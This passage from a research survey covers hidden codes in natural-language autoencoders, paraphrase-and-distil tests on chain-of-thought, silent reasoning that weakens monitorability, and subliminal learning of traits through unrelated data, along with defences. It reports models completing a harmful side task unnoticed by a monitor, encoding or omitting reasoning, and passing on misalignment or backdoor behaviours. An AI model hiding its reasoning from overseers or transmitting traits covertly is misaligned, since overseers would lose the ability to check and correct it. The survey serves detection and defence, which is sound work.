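Qwen's reconstructor was no better than Gemma's at rejecting false claims for Qwen's pair, so there was no sign of a private code there in this test. For Gemma's pair, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's by 12 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 19.9). But when the true account was a paraphrase, it did 18 points worse than Qwen's, which Denamganaï could not explain. The evidence for a private code in Gemma's pair is therefore mixed.

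The two reconstructors are not fully independent, because both pairs come from the same recipe, which starts with summaries written by Claude. If both reconstructors learned the same odd convention from those summaries, swapping the reconstructors would not reveal it.

Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin, who measured the reconstructions themselves. One model's reconstructor could still use another model's descriptions, but the switch undid roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The loss could reflect private conventions learned by each describer and its reconstructor, but it could also arise because the two models represent the same text differently. It is therefore an upper limit on what a private code contributed.

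### Private codes in texts with known content

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found much clearer codes in small artificial systems. A program generated stories and marketplace scenes by filling in a fixed template, so the truth about every activation was known exactly. Dingeto tested whether the reconstructor relied on a claim by changing only that claim and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. A false claim that the reconstruction depended on was a candidate for a private code.

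Such claims appeared in all five runs with standard training. In the blanks they filled, the share of claims that the reconstructor used was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. One code filled a blank whose real value came later in the text than the activation. The verbalizer had no access to that value, so the pair was using the blank only to pass other information.

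Dingeto then trained a second reconstructor that never saw the audited verbalizer's output. The verbalizer's original partner had relied on 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded blanks, while the new reconstructor relied on 8% to 23%. Both used the true claims, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. The result barely changed when the new reconstructor had learned from sentences with different wording and order that had only the words in the blanks in common. The codes were in the claims themselves, so a paraphraser would have preserved them.

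These systems were tiny, and their descriptions always made a claim in every blank, which gave the pair convenient places for a code. The experiments show that joint training can produce meaning codes, but they don't show how common such codes are in NLAs for large models.

Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study instead of disturbing the text. It trains extra predictors along with the model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. NLAs trained on the resulting models stated these facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. The remedy made the model only 0.001 nats worse at predicting text. It made Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, about 0.010 nats worse, and a new verbalizer for that model stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time.

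### False details that carry no code

Many false statements in the descriptions are probably just mistakes. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Such errors were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable.

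A wrong detail like this can still help the reconstructor, because the title of a Korean chronicle suggests Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, the reconstruction suffered more from deleting a true claim than a false one, and more from deleting a false but related claim than an unrelated one. A false claim can therefore convey correct information about the theme in a way any reader could follow.

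Dingeto found that changing a specific claim in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower limit, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related check where a topic was known to be present, the method recovered it only 28% of the time. The overall score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, so most of the score came from the general subject of the text.

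The following table shows how the usual tests should respond to each kind of content, assuming the tests are sensitive enough.

| What the description contains | Paraphrase the text | Reverse the claim | Use an independent reconstructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true claim that the reconstructor uses | Little change | Score falls | Little change |
| A surface code | Score falls | Little change | Score falls |
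| A false claim that serves as a private code | Little change | Score falls | Score falls |
| A false claim that nothing depends on | Little change | Little change | Little change |

A paraphrase test doesn't show whether a description is true, because it gives the same result for a true claim, a false claim with a private meaning and a plain error. To find false statements, an auditor has to compare the description with the text the model was reading, but this comparison can't check claims about the model's plans or intentions.

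An experiment that Denamganaï cites shows that the reconstruction score depends little on truth. Researchers warm-started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately implausible summaries. After reinforcement learning, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's. Before reinforcement learning, 21% of the ordinary NLA's claims were judged plausible.

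The implausible NLA's high score has at least two possible explanations. A few correct fragments in each description may have been enough to rebuild most of the vector. Or the false claims may have varied systematically with the text, forming a private code that the reconstructor could learn. Testing the descriptions with an independent reconstructor would help to distinguish between these explanations.

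Descriptions also leave out information that the activations contain. Denamganaï gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one answer, and tested whether the descriptions revealed that the hint had changed the model's choice. Given one case where the hint had changed the choice and one where it hadn't, a simple classifier working on the activation vectors scored the first higher about 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. None of the 465 descriptions mentioned a hint. Qwen's own reconstructor could recover hardly any of this information from the descriptions either, so the verbalizer seems to have omitted it rather than encoded it in their wording.

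### Changing the training

The paraphrase tests by Fraser-Taliente's team, Dingeto and Denamganaï all altered descriptions after training had finished, so the verbalizer and reconstructor never had to get information through a paraphraser to earn a reward. The small losses suggest that placing a paraphraser between them would reduce reconstruction quality only slightly at first, but they don't show how large the reduction would be after thousands of training steps. Training with a paraphraser would remove the pair's incentive to develop surface codes but leave its incentive to develop meaning codes.

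Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones to the verbalizer's training. A language model checked the claims against the text. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, another open model, for 500 steps in the usual way, then for 50 more with the added reward and penalty.

The checkable claims in the descriptions became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that the descriptions less often mentioned concepts the researchers had added to the model's activations. When the same reward applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since a verbalizer can avoid errors by making no definite claims.

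This reward discourages codes made of false statements, which paraphrasing leaves intact. A verbalizer can still send information by choosing which true things to mention.

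## Tests on the reasoning that models write

When a language model writes a chain of thought, it is both sender and receiver, because it reads back each step to work out the next. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems mainly rewards the final answer, so any feature of the text that helps the model reach the correct one can become more common, whether or not people can understand it. For example, a model might come to use a numbered list when it predicts a negative answer and bullet points when it predicts a positive one. It could then rely on the type of list a page later, while a person checking the reasoning would see an ordinary list.

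If the wording carries information in this way, changing it while keeping the meaning should make the model's answers worse. The simplest test is to stop the model partway, have a paraphraser reword what it has written so far, and let the model continue from the new text.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) reworded the beginning of a model's reasoning, had the model write the rest, and recorded its answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit of reasoning did not seem to come from its particular phrasing. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length gave no such benefit. These experiments predate the long reinforcement learning runs that now teach models to reason, which give a private code much more opportunity to develop.

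A drop in accuracy would have been harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to reason in its own style may do worse when it has to continue from text in another style, even if it uses no hidden code. Researchers at Anthropic had this problem in 2025 when they tried paraphrasing each paragraph as a newer model wrote it. The procedure seemed to distract the model, and even asking it to divide its thoughts into marked blocks disrupted it.

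### Training on paraphrased reasoning

The Anthropic researchers avoided the problem by training new models on the paraphrases, so that the reworded style would be familiar. The test has four steps:

1. Collect reasoning texts that led to correct answers.
2. Have another model paraphrase them.
3. Take two copies of the base model, the network as it was before it learned to reason by reinforcement, and train one on the original texts and the other on the paraphrases.
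4. Give both copies the same new problems and compare their accuracy.

If the original texts contain a useful code that paraphrasing destroys, the copy trained on the originals should score higher than the copy trained on paraphrases, because only the first can learn the code. This is a paraphrase-and-distil test, where distillation means training one model to imitate another's output.

The researchers took 10,000 correct mathematical reasoning texts from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paraphrased them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested both copies on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and sampled 1,500 answers. The copies' accuracy differed by about 1.4 percentage points. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points compared with answering directly, so little of that gain depended on anything the paraphraser had removed.

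The copies did need the reasoning. The researchers also trained models to leave the reasoning blank, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and both versions performed poorly. Counting gives a model thousands of extra steps of internal computation but no useful text to read back.

Paraphrasing the texts in separate chunks made the style less consistent and gave slightly worse results. Weaker base models scored much lower overall, but training on paraphrases instead of originals again made little difference.

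The paraphrases were flawed. In one example, the model correctly worked out that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and decided to double-check, but the paraphrase said the result was wrong. The copy trained on such texts learned to announce errors where there were none. The paraphraser also kept several unnecessary steps, such as turning −0.5 into −5/10 and then into −1/2. A model could encode information in its choice of such steps rather than in its wording, and this paraphraser would have passed it on.

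Deleting words at random before training was a cruder test and gave less informative results. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. If the originals contained a fragile code, deletion should have lowered accuracy more for them than for the paraphrases, but there was no significant difference. However, base models have difficulty imitating badly damaged text, which may have hidden any effect of a code.

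Anthropic later used the same test to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a model based on Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased 11,000 mathematical reasoning texts from Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning. The new paraphraser left long passages unchanged less often than the one from 2025. Anthropic also cut the visible answers down to the final result, so the copies could not learn the method from an explanation outside the reasoning.

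The two copies performed very similarly on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning. It tested a version from late in training because it assumed that a code would develop gradually and already be visible by then.

This test could have missed a small effect, such as a code worth three or four points. Each copy answered each of the competition's 30 problems 16 times, for a total of 480 answers per copy. With that many answers, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about six points in either direction.

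### When the paraphrase keeps the code

Anwar and colleagues compare ways to detect hidden reasoning and point out that the paraphrase-and-distil test cannot detect a code that survives paraphrasing. Both sets of training texts then contain the code, so both copies can learn it and their scores match, as they would if there were no code. This matters in practice because light paraphrasing defeated only one of the six codes in their loan experiment.

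A paraphraser can change every instance of a surface code without destroying the code. Suppose a numbered list always means that an equation follows, and a bulleted list means that none does. If the paraphraser consistently swaps the two, the type of list still predicts whether an equation follows, and a new model can learn the reversed rule. To remove the information, the paraphraser has to use the same type of list every time or choose between them at random.

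The best reply is that Anthropic's paraphraser did some of both. Its instructions included rules for a standard format, and the researchers sampled its output with some randomness, so the wording varied in ways unrelated to the content. They thought it very likely that this had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and content. If the benefit of a code shrinks in proportion to how much of it the paraphraser destroys, then

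largest benefit from a code = difference between the copies / fraction of the code destroyed

With a difference of 1.4 points and a fraction of one fifth, the code can account for at most 7 points of accuracy, which is small compared with the 50 or more that reasoning adds. A difference of five points would have been much more worrying, because a code could then account for up to 25.

The estimate of 7 points is uncertain. Even if the 1,500 answers were independent, the sampling error is large enough that the true difference could plausibly be as much as five points, which would raise the limit to 25 points. The fraction destroyed is also a judgement, based on reading the paraphrases.

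The benefit of a code also doesn't have to shrink in proportion to the damage. Suppose a model writes the same bit in five places and the paraphraser randomises each place with 20% probability. Each place then has the wrong bit 10% of the time, but a majority vote among the five is wrong less than 1% of the time. The code would keep almost all of its benefit, and the two copies would score about the same.

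Such a robust surface code seems unlikely to have developed by accident, though. In the experiments with communicating agents, redundancy appeared when the agents trained with damaged messages. Nobody paraphrased Claude's reasoning while it was learning to reason, so a code in its word choice or punctuation would have worked without redundancy.

This reply does not work for meaning codes, which need no special training to survive paraphrasing. If the paraphraser destroyed only 2% of such a code, the same 1.4-point difference would be compatible with a benefit of 70 points. That may be more than reasoning adds in total, so the test would set no useful limit on the code's benefit.

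The test can also miss a code if the training set is too small. The copy trained on the originals has to learn the code from about 10,000 examples, although the original model may have developed it over much longer reinforcement learning. If that is too few, neither copy learns the code and their scores match. The copy trained on the originals should then score below the original model, but it might do so anyway because it has had much less training.

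A result of "no difference" is therefore good evidence against a code in wording, punctuation or layout, provided that the paraphraser really scrambles the code, a new model can learn it from the examples, and it contributes substantially to accuracy. A judge who only reads the text would miss a code that is statistically indistinguishable from innocent text. Anwar and colleagues grant that the test can reveal even such a code, because it measures the text's effect on the model rather than its appearance.

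The test can't detect hidden information that doesn't affect the score. For example, a model's choice of synonyms could encode a prediction that it is being tested, and its math score would stay the same.

Mathematics also puts little pressure on a model to hide its reasoning. A private code might save space, but the model loses no reward by stating openly that it is about to factor a polynomial. The pressure is much greater when a model earns a reward by breaking a rule and loses it if a monitor detects this, so the results for mathematics may not carry over to that situation.

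### Odd wording

Some reasoning looks strange even before anyone tests it. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues published a passage from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Anwar and colleagues, who reproduce the passage, could not tell whether its unusual wording was harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

A model might keep writing "harbour" in the middle of its calculations. The word may be a leftover habit that training never removed because it was harmless. If the model writes it after every step of every problem, the word carries no information, because the reader can predict it.

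A strange word in the model's reasoning may also be a kind of jargon. If "harbour" always appears just before the model checks its units, the word carries information, and an outsider could learn its meaning by comparing enough examples. Like a private abbreviation in a student's notes, such a word can arise without anyone intending to hide anything.

To prove that the word is part of a code, researchers would have to show that it varies with something the text does not otherwise reveal and that the model uses it. They could delete or move the word and see whether the answers change. This test has the same problem as paraphrasing during reasoning, because a model used to seeing the word may answer differently just because it is missing.

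The paraphrase-and-distil test suits this case well. A paraphraser that can't interpret "harbour" will probably drop the word or replace it with something more natural. If the word helped the model with the task, the copy trained on the paraphrases should do worse. Measuring the steganographic gap can also help. If the gap is close to zero, the odd words probably don't carry hidden information relevant to the task.

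Anwar and colleagues argue that looking for strange text is an unreliable way to detect hidden messages, because harmless quirks of training can produce bizarre wording and a hidden message can sit in prose that looks normal. What counts as normal also differs between models and training methods.

### Reasoning that is never written down

A model can also leave a step of its reasoning out of the text altogether. It does a large calculation inside the network before writing each token, and if it can work out an intermediate result there, it does not have to write that result down. The text may then contain no information about the result, even hidden, in which case paraphrasing can neither remove nor reveal it.

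Leaving information out of written reasoning can be easier than encoding it. In one test in the Opus 4.6 system card, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a weaker monitoring model's suspicion. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggests that the new model either described the side task in less suspicious terms or omitted it.

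Opus 4.6 still did better when it could write in private. It completed the side task without getting caught 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and 46% of the time when it had a scratchpad hidden from the monitor. The model apparently benefited from writing down a plan, and reading its reasoning still gave the monitor an advantage.

That advantage may be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

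One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about six minutes.

The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better at this than older ones but had difficulty doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit content, the test does not show how often they do so in normal use.

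The ability to reason silently seems to come largely from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The usual measure of how well it has learned is perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, or three bits per token. Lower is better.

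OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a written chain of thought. Some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

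The link with perplexity may arise because predicting mathematics text trains a model to calculate without writing out the steps. To predict the next word well, the model often has to work out a result before the text states it. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, so a correlation across models can't by itself separate the effect of better prediction from the effect of size.

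The correlation matters because better prediction is one of the main aims of pretraining, so silent reasoning can improve without anyone intending it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same correlation and urges all leading companies to publish how their models' silent reasoning changes with perplexity. draganover also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times and so can do more calculation before it writes anything.

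Silent reasoning also makes the paraphrase tests harder to interpret. If a model can solve a problem without its written reasoning, paraphrasing that reasoning will not lower its accuracy, even if the text contains a code. This was not a serious concern in the 2025 experiment, because models without reasoning scored more than 50 points lower. It would be a concern for a model like GPT-6 Astra. Students taking the AIME have an average of 12 minutes per problem, so a model that can silently solve 40-minute problems could probably answer many of them without written reasoning. To run a paraphrase test on such a model, researchers would need much harder problems and would first have to show that the model cannot solve them silently.

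## Tests on training data that carries hidden traits

Training one language model on another's output, as in the paraphrase-and-distil test, can also pass on information unrelated to the task. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in a paper that *Nature* published in 2026. A teacher model with a trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the data acquires the trait.

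In the main experiment of *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) to tell a teacher model that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and a student model trained on the rest without the system prompt. When asked 50 questions about its favourite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

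Program code and mathematical reasoning also transmitted traits. Numbers written by a misaligned teacher did too, even after Cloud and colleagues removed those with negative associations. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transmitted a learned skill, behaviours that appear only after a trigger, and a tendency to hack in a chess environment.

Filters catch some obvious leaks. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model that preferred lions continue lists of human names. A language-model judge removed Lionel, Leo and Leon, but lists of names still transmitted all nine animal preferences they tested.

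### A channel without a deliberate sender

In subliminal learning, the teacher's trait slightly changes the probability of each number the teacher might write, and the student picks up these changes by imitating the teacher's answers. The teacher's weights are fixed while it writes, and it gets no feedback from the student, so unlike the network that drew the street maps, it is not rewarded for passing on hidden information.

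The usual system prompt also includes an instruction to imbue answers with love for the animal, which weakens this description because the teacher could take it as a request to send a signal. But Cloud and colleagues also saw transmission from teachers that had acquired the trait through training and had no such prompt.

The teacher can't adapt to a warden who disturbs the data, which should make the warden's job easier. However, a trait contains very little information compared with what the data set can carry. Ten thousand lists of ten three-digit numbers can carry about a million bits, while identifying one of 30 animals takes about 4.9 bits. An ideal receiver would therefore need only about 0.0005 bit per list. Real students need far more data than this suggests. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem, because each number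 gives only a noisy indication of the teacher's probabilities.

### Why the models have to be related

Subliminal learning works reliably only when the teacher and student start from the same base model. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. If the two models share their starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

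The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the student's weights by

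Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

To check whether the student has moved towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. For example, suppose one weight affects both how often a model writes 087 and how often it names owls. A student that learns to write 087 more often will change that weight and name owls more often too. In a model with different starting weights, 087 may have no connection to owls, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

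The theorem covers only one step and gives its direction but not its size. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such a prompt acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they cancelled this vector inside the teacher but left the prompt in place, students acquired almost none of the trait. The vector's effect on numbers differs between models. Vectors taken from OLMo, an open model, made OLMo worse at predicting number lists written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

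The shared base model therefore works rather like a shared secret key, although nobody has to agree on it.

### A fragile effect

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here A and B are narrow matrices, r is their rank, which limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets the correction's strength. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transmission rises and then falls as the rank increases. A preference for cats transmitted best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. Blank and colleagues also saw no transmission with full training in three models. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did see it with full training of Gemma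 3 4B, although in most runs it vanished later in training. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains the strong effects found on that service.

A test of a disturbance therefore needs a control run that shows clear transmission under the same settings without the disturbance. It also needs to measure more than the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared the gains in log-probability for 30 possible answers in each test. In 75% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald, so a warden who tested only for emerald would underestimate the transmission.

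### Rewording the prompts

Each training example consists of a prompt, such as a request for more numbers, and the teacher's answer. Schrodi and colleagues (2026), who had shown subliminal learning in Gemma 3 4B, tested paraphrasing the prompts. Gisler and colleagues report that transmission fell when the student was given a paraphrase of the prompt the teacher had answered.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tests the same approach on five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The teachers wrote out their reasoning for school mathematics problems from GSM8K. GPT-5 then produced 5,184 versions of the answer-format instruction, and each example received one at random. The teachers' answers, which carry the hidden signal, stayed the same, and many students still acquired the trait.

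Rewording a prompt can still have an effect because the trait depends on context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student named wolves 98% of the time with that system prompt, but only 1% of the time with Qwen's usual one. A student trained on reworded prompts may also have the trait but show it only in some contexts, so a low score under one test prompt isn't good evidence that the trait is gone.

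### Paraphrases written by the biased model

Gisler and colleagues also studied rewritten answers, but had the biased model do the rewriting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. GPT-4.1 nano, with a system prompt that described it as loving a particular animal, paraphrased them. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases. A language-model judge discarded any paraphrase that did not closely preserve the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the sentences that had passed.

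Students of the teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls. The difference for owls was not statistically significant.

The teacher also paraphrased sentences that insulted its favourite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The rise was 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles, about the same as with unrelated sentences. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the rise. The study did not measure any loss in task performance, because the paraphrases served no other purpose.

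The teacher transmitted a trait by paraphrasing content that someone else had chosen, which shows that a teacher can transmit a trait through wording alone. Because the teacher did the paraphrasing itself, these results don't show that paraphrasing fails as a defence.

### Rewriting by another model

If the signal is a surface code, carried by the wording, a neutral paraphraser should remove much of it. No one seems to have published a test of this on Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases, with or without a model from another family.

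The earlier tests with planted messages suggest that a little information would survive paraphrasing. Ten thousand sentences of about 100 characters come to 1,000 kilobytes, which could carry 3,000 bits at the rate of three bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt found after paraphrasing. That is far more than it takes to name an animal. But the rate came from senders designed to hide messages efficiently, and a student in training is a much weaker receiver. It is an open question whether a real student would still acquire the trait.

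The nearest test used data made deliberately to influence a model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that this influence survived when another model paraphrased every example, and that it passed between different models. Gisler and colleagues note that in related work on ordinary answers, some semantic associations with the trait remained after filtering. Such associations would carry the trait through meaning, so the result may not apply to traits carried only by wording.

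A student trained on paraphrased data imitates the paraphraser's wording, so the paraphraser also becomes a teacher. If the two share a base model, the paraphraser could pass on its own traits. A paraphraser from another model family would therefore probably be safer.

Number lists can't be paraphrased in the usual sense, since changing a number changes the content. But if the student only needs practice writing lists in the right format, a warden can replace the teacher's numbers with randomly generated ones, which closes the channel completely. Random replacement doesn't work for mathematical reasoning, where the particular numbers matter.

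### Adding other data

Clarke and colleagues cite a result by Schrodi and colleagues in which diluting the data with 25% from an unbiased teacher nearly ended transmission of the hidden trait.

Clarke and colleagues' own experiments show that adding clean data can also help a hidden trait transfer. They told a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for prompts that contained the name Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from a neutral teacher, written for prompts with other names or none, the student answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for no others. Extra training steps on the original 5,000 lists did not produce this effect.

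In the original lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can link German to the task. The link then has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, so training links German to the name instead. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that the student shows is

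L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

The data contain n_p examples from the biased teacher and n_c clean ones. The similarity q is 1 if the clean examples are for the same task and 0 if they are unrelated, and a and c represent the pull back towards the original model. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 biased lists give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 similar clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions did give 0% German answers.

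When the researchers removed the names from every prompt, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggest that a warden who mixes data from several sources should first remove features that identify the source, but they have not tested this defence.

### Noise and rounding

Nobody seems to have published a test that replaces a random share of the numbers in each answer, or that rounds the numbers. Rounding three-digit numbers to the nearest ten would leave up to 6.6 of the roughly 10 bits of information in each number. This would block transmission of a trait only if most of the usable signal were in the last digit.

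Nief and colleagues varied how randomly the teacher picked each number. A preference for cats transmitted best when the teacher always wrote its most probable number, but a preference for eagles transmitted better with more randomness. They suggest that the trait sometimes changes the probabilities without changing which number is most probable. For example, if the trait raises one number's probability from 20% to 25% while another stays at 40%, a teacher that always picks the most probable number makes the same choice with or without the trait. A more random teacher picks the less probable number more often than it would without the trait, and the difference is detectable over many lists.

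Schrodi and colleagues disturbed the data more selectively. They found that much of the signal lies in a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would write different things. When they ignored these tokens in training, transmission largely stopped. But a warden has to know which preferences to compare in order to find them.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, tested rounding on the student's weights. They gave two copies of Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for pandas, then compressed the weights, as companies often do to save memory. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. At 4 bits, one standard method raised the average probability of answering "panda" from about 55% to 64%, while another lowered it to 29%. Models trained on neutral numbers stayed near 17%. The two methods' rounding errors were almost equal in size, so the difference came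 from how the errors were arranged. Gaussian noise of similar size lowered the probability by 1 to 22 points in three trials.

A preference learned from text that openly praised pandas was much more stable than the hidden preference, which was evidently sensitive to small changes in the weights. Rounding could strengthen the hidden preference as easily as weaken it.

### Liminal training

Yanagisawa and colleagues' own defence, liminal training, leaves the data alone and restricts how the student learns from them. It adds a KL penalty for moving away from the base model's word probabilities:

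loss = imitation loss + λ × KL(base model ‖ student)

The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The student therefore has to stay close to its original behaviour at first but can move further from it later. The method doesn't require knowing what the trait is, although Egan and colleagues write that all existing defences do.

The table shows changes from the base model in percentage points, averaged over several animals. The preference figures are also averaged over training, because preferences often rose and then fell.

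| Model | Preference, numbers: ordinary | Preference, numbers: liminal | Preference, reasoning: ordinary | Preference, reasoning: liminal | Mathematics: ordinary | Mathematics: liminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.2 | +0.1 | +1.1 | 0.0 | +28.7 | +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +3.4 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.1 | +14.9 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +9.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +12.5 | +13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +34.8 | +27.5 |
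| Gemma 3 4B | +2.2 | +0.5 | +13.3 | +4.1 | +23.9 | +25.4 |

Liminal training removed nearly all of the effect where number data had transmitted the trait strongly, and about two thirds of it in Gemma's reasoning data. The average gain in mathematics fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points, but Llama lost 7.3 points. Several models had acquired so little of the trait to begin with that they are a poor test of the defence.

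Paraphrasing prompts and freezing the early layers both gave less consistent results than liminal training. Schrodi and colleagues had tried freezing the early layers because those layers are important for transmission. Freezing more layers only partly reduced the trait and increasingly harmed mathematics performance.

The timing of the penalty matters a lot. In another experiment, researchers trained a student on math solutions written in French, then asked it questions in English. With ordinary training, it answered in French 75% of the time and solved 59% of the problems. A penalty during only the first pass reduced these figures to 7% and 56%. A penalty during only the last pass reduced them to 39% and 42%. French is visible in the data, so this wasn't a covert channel, but the comparison suggests that preventing a trait early reduces accuracy less than suppressing it later.

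Yanagisawa and colleagues do not know why an early penalty works. They also failed to transmit misalignment reliably, so they could not test the defence against it.

### Removing the trait from the weights

A warden can also let the student learn the trait and remove it afterwards. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, looks for a change in the weights that a teacher's data causes regardless of subject. They train copies of one base model on different kinds of data from the same teacher, such as lists of names, program code and news summaries. Each kind of data teaches different skills, but the trait should change the weights in much the same way in every copy.

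Let Δ̄ be the average change in the weights and S the covariance matrix of the changes across data sets. The estimated direction of the trait is S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1. When directions vary independently, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three data sets change the weights by 1.05, 0.9 and 1.05 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill. Dividing by the variances, 0.005 and 10.7, gives 200 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill before scaling.

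The researchers tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animal preferences and ten kinds of data. For each test, they estimated the direction from nine kinds of data and removed it from a student that had trained on the tenth. This suppressed the preference with almost no loss in task performance.

The method can also reveal an unknown trait. When the researchers pushed the weights much further along the estimated direction, the model began naming the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A warden could then write a test for that trait and use it to choose how much to remove.

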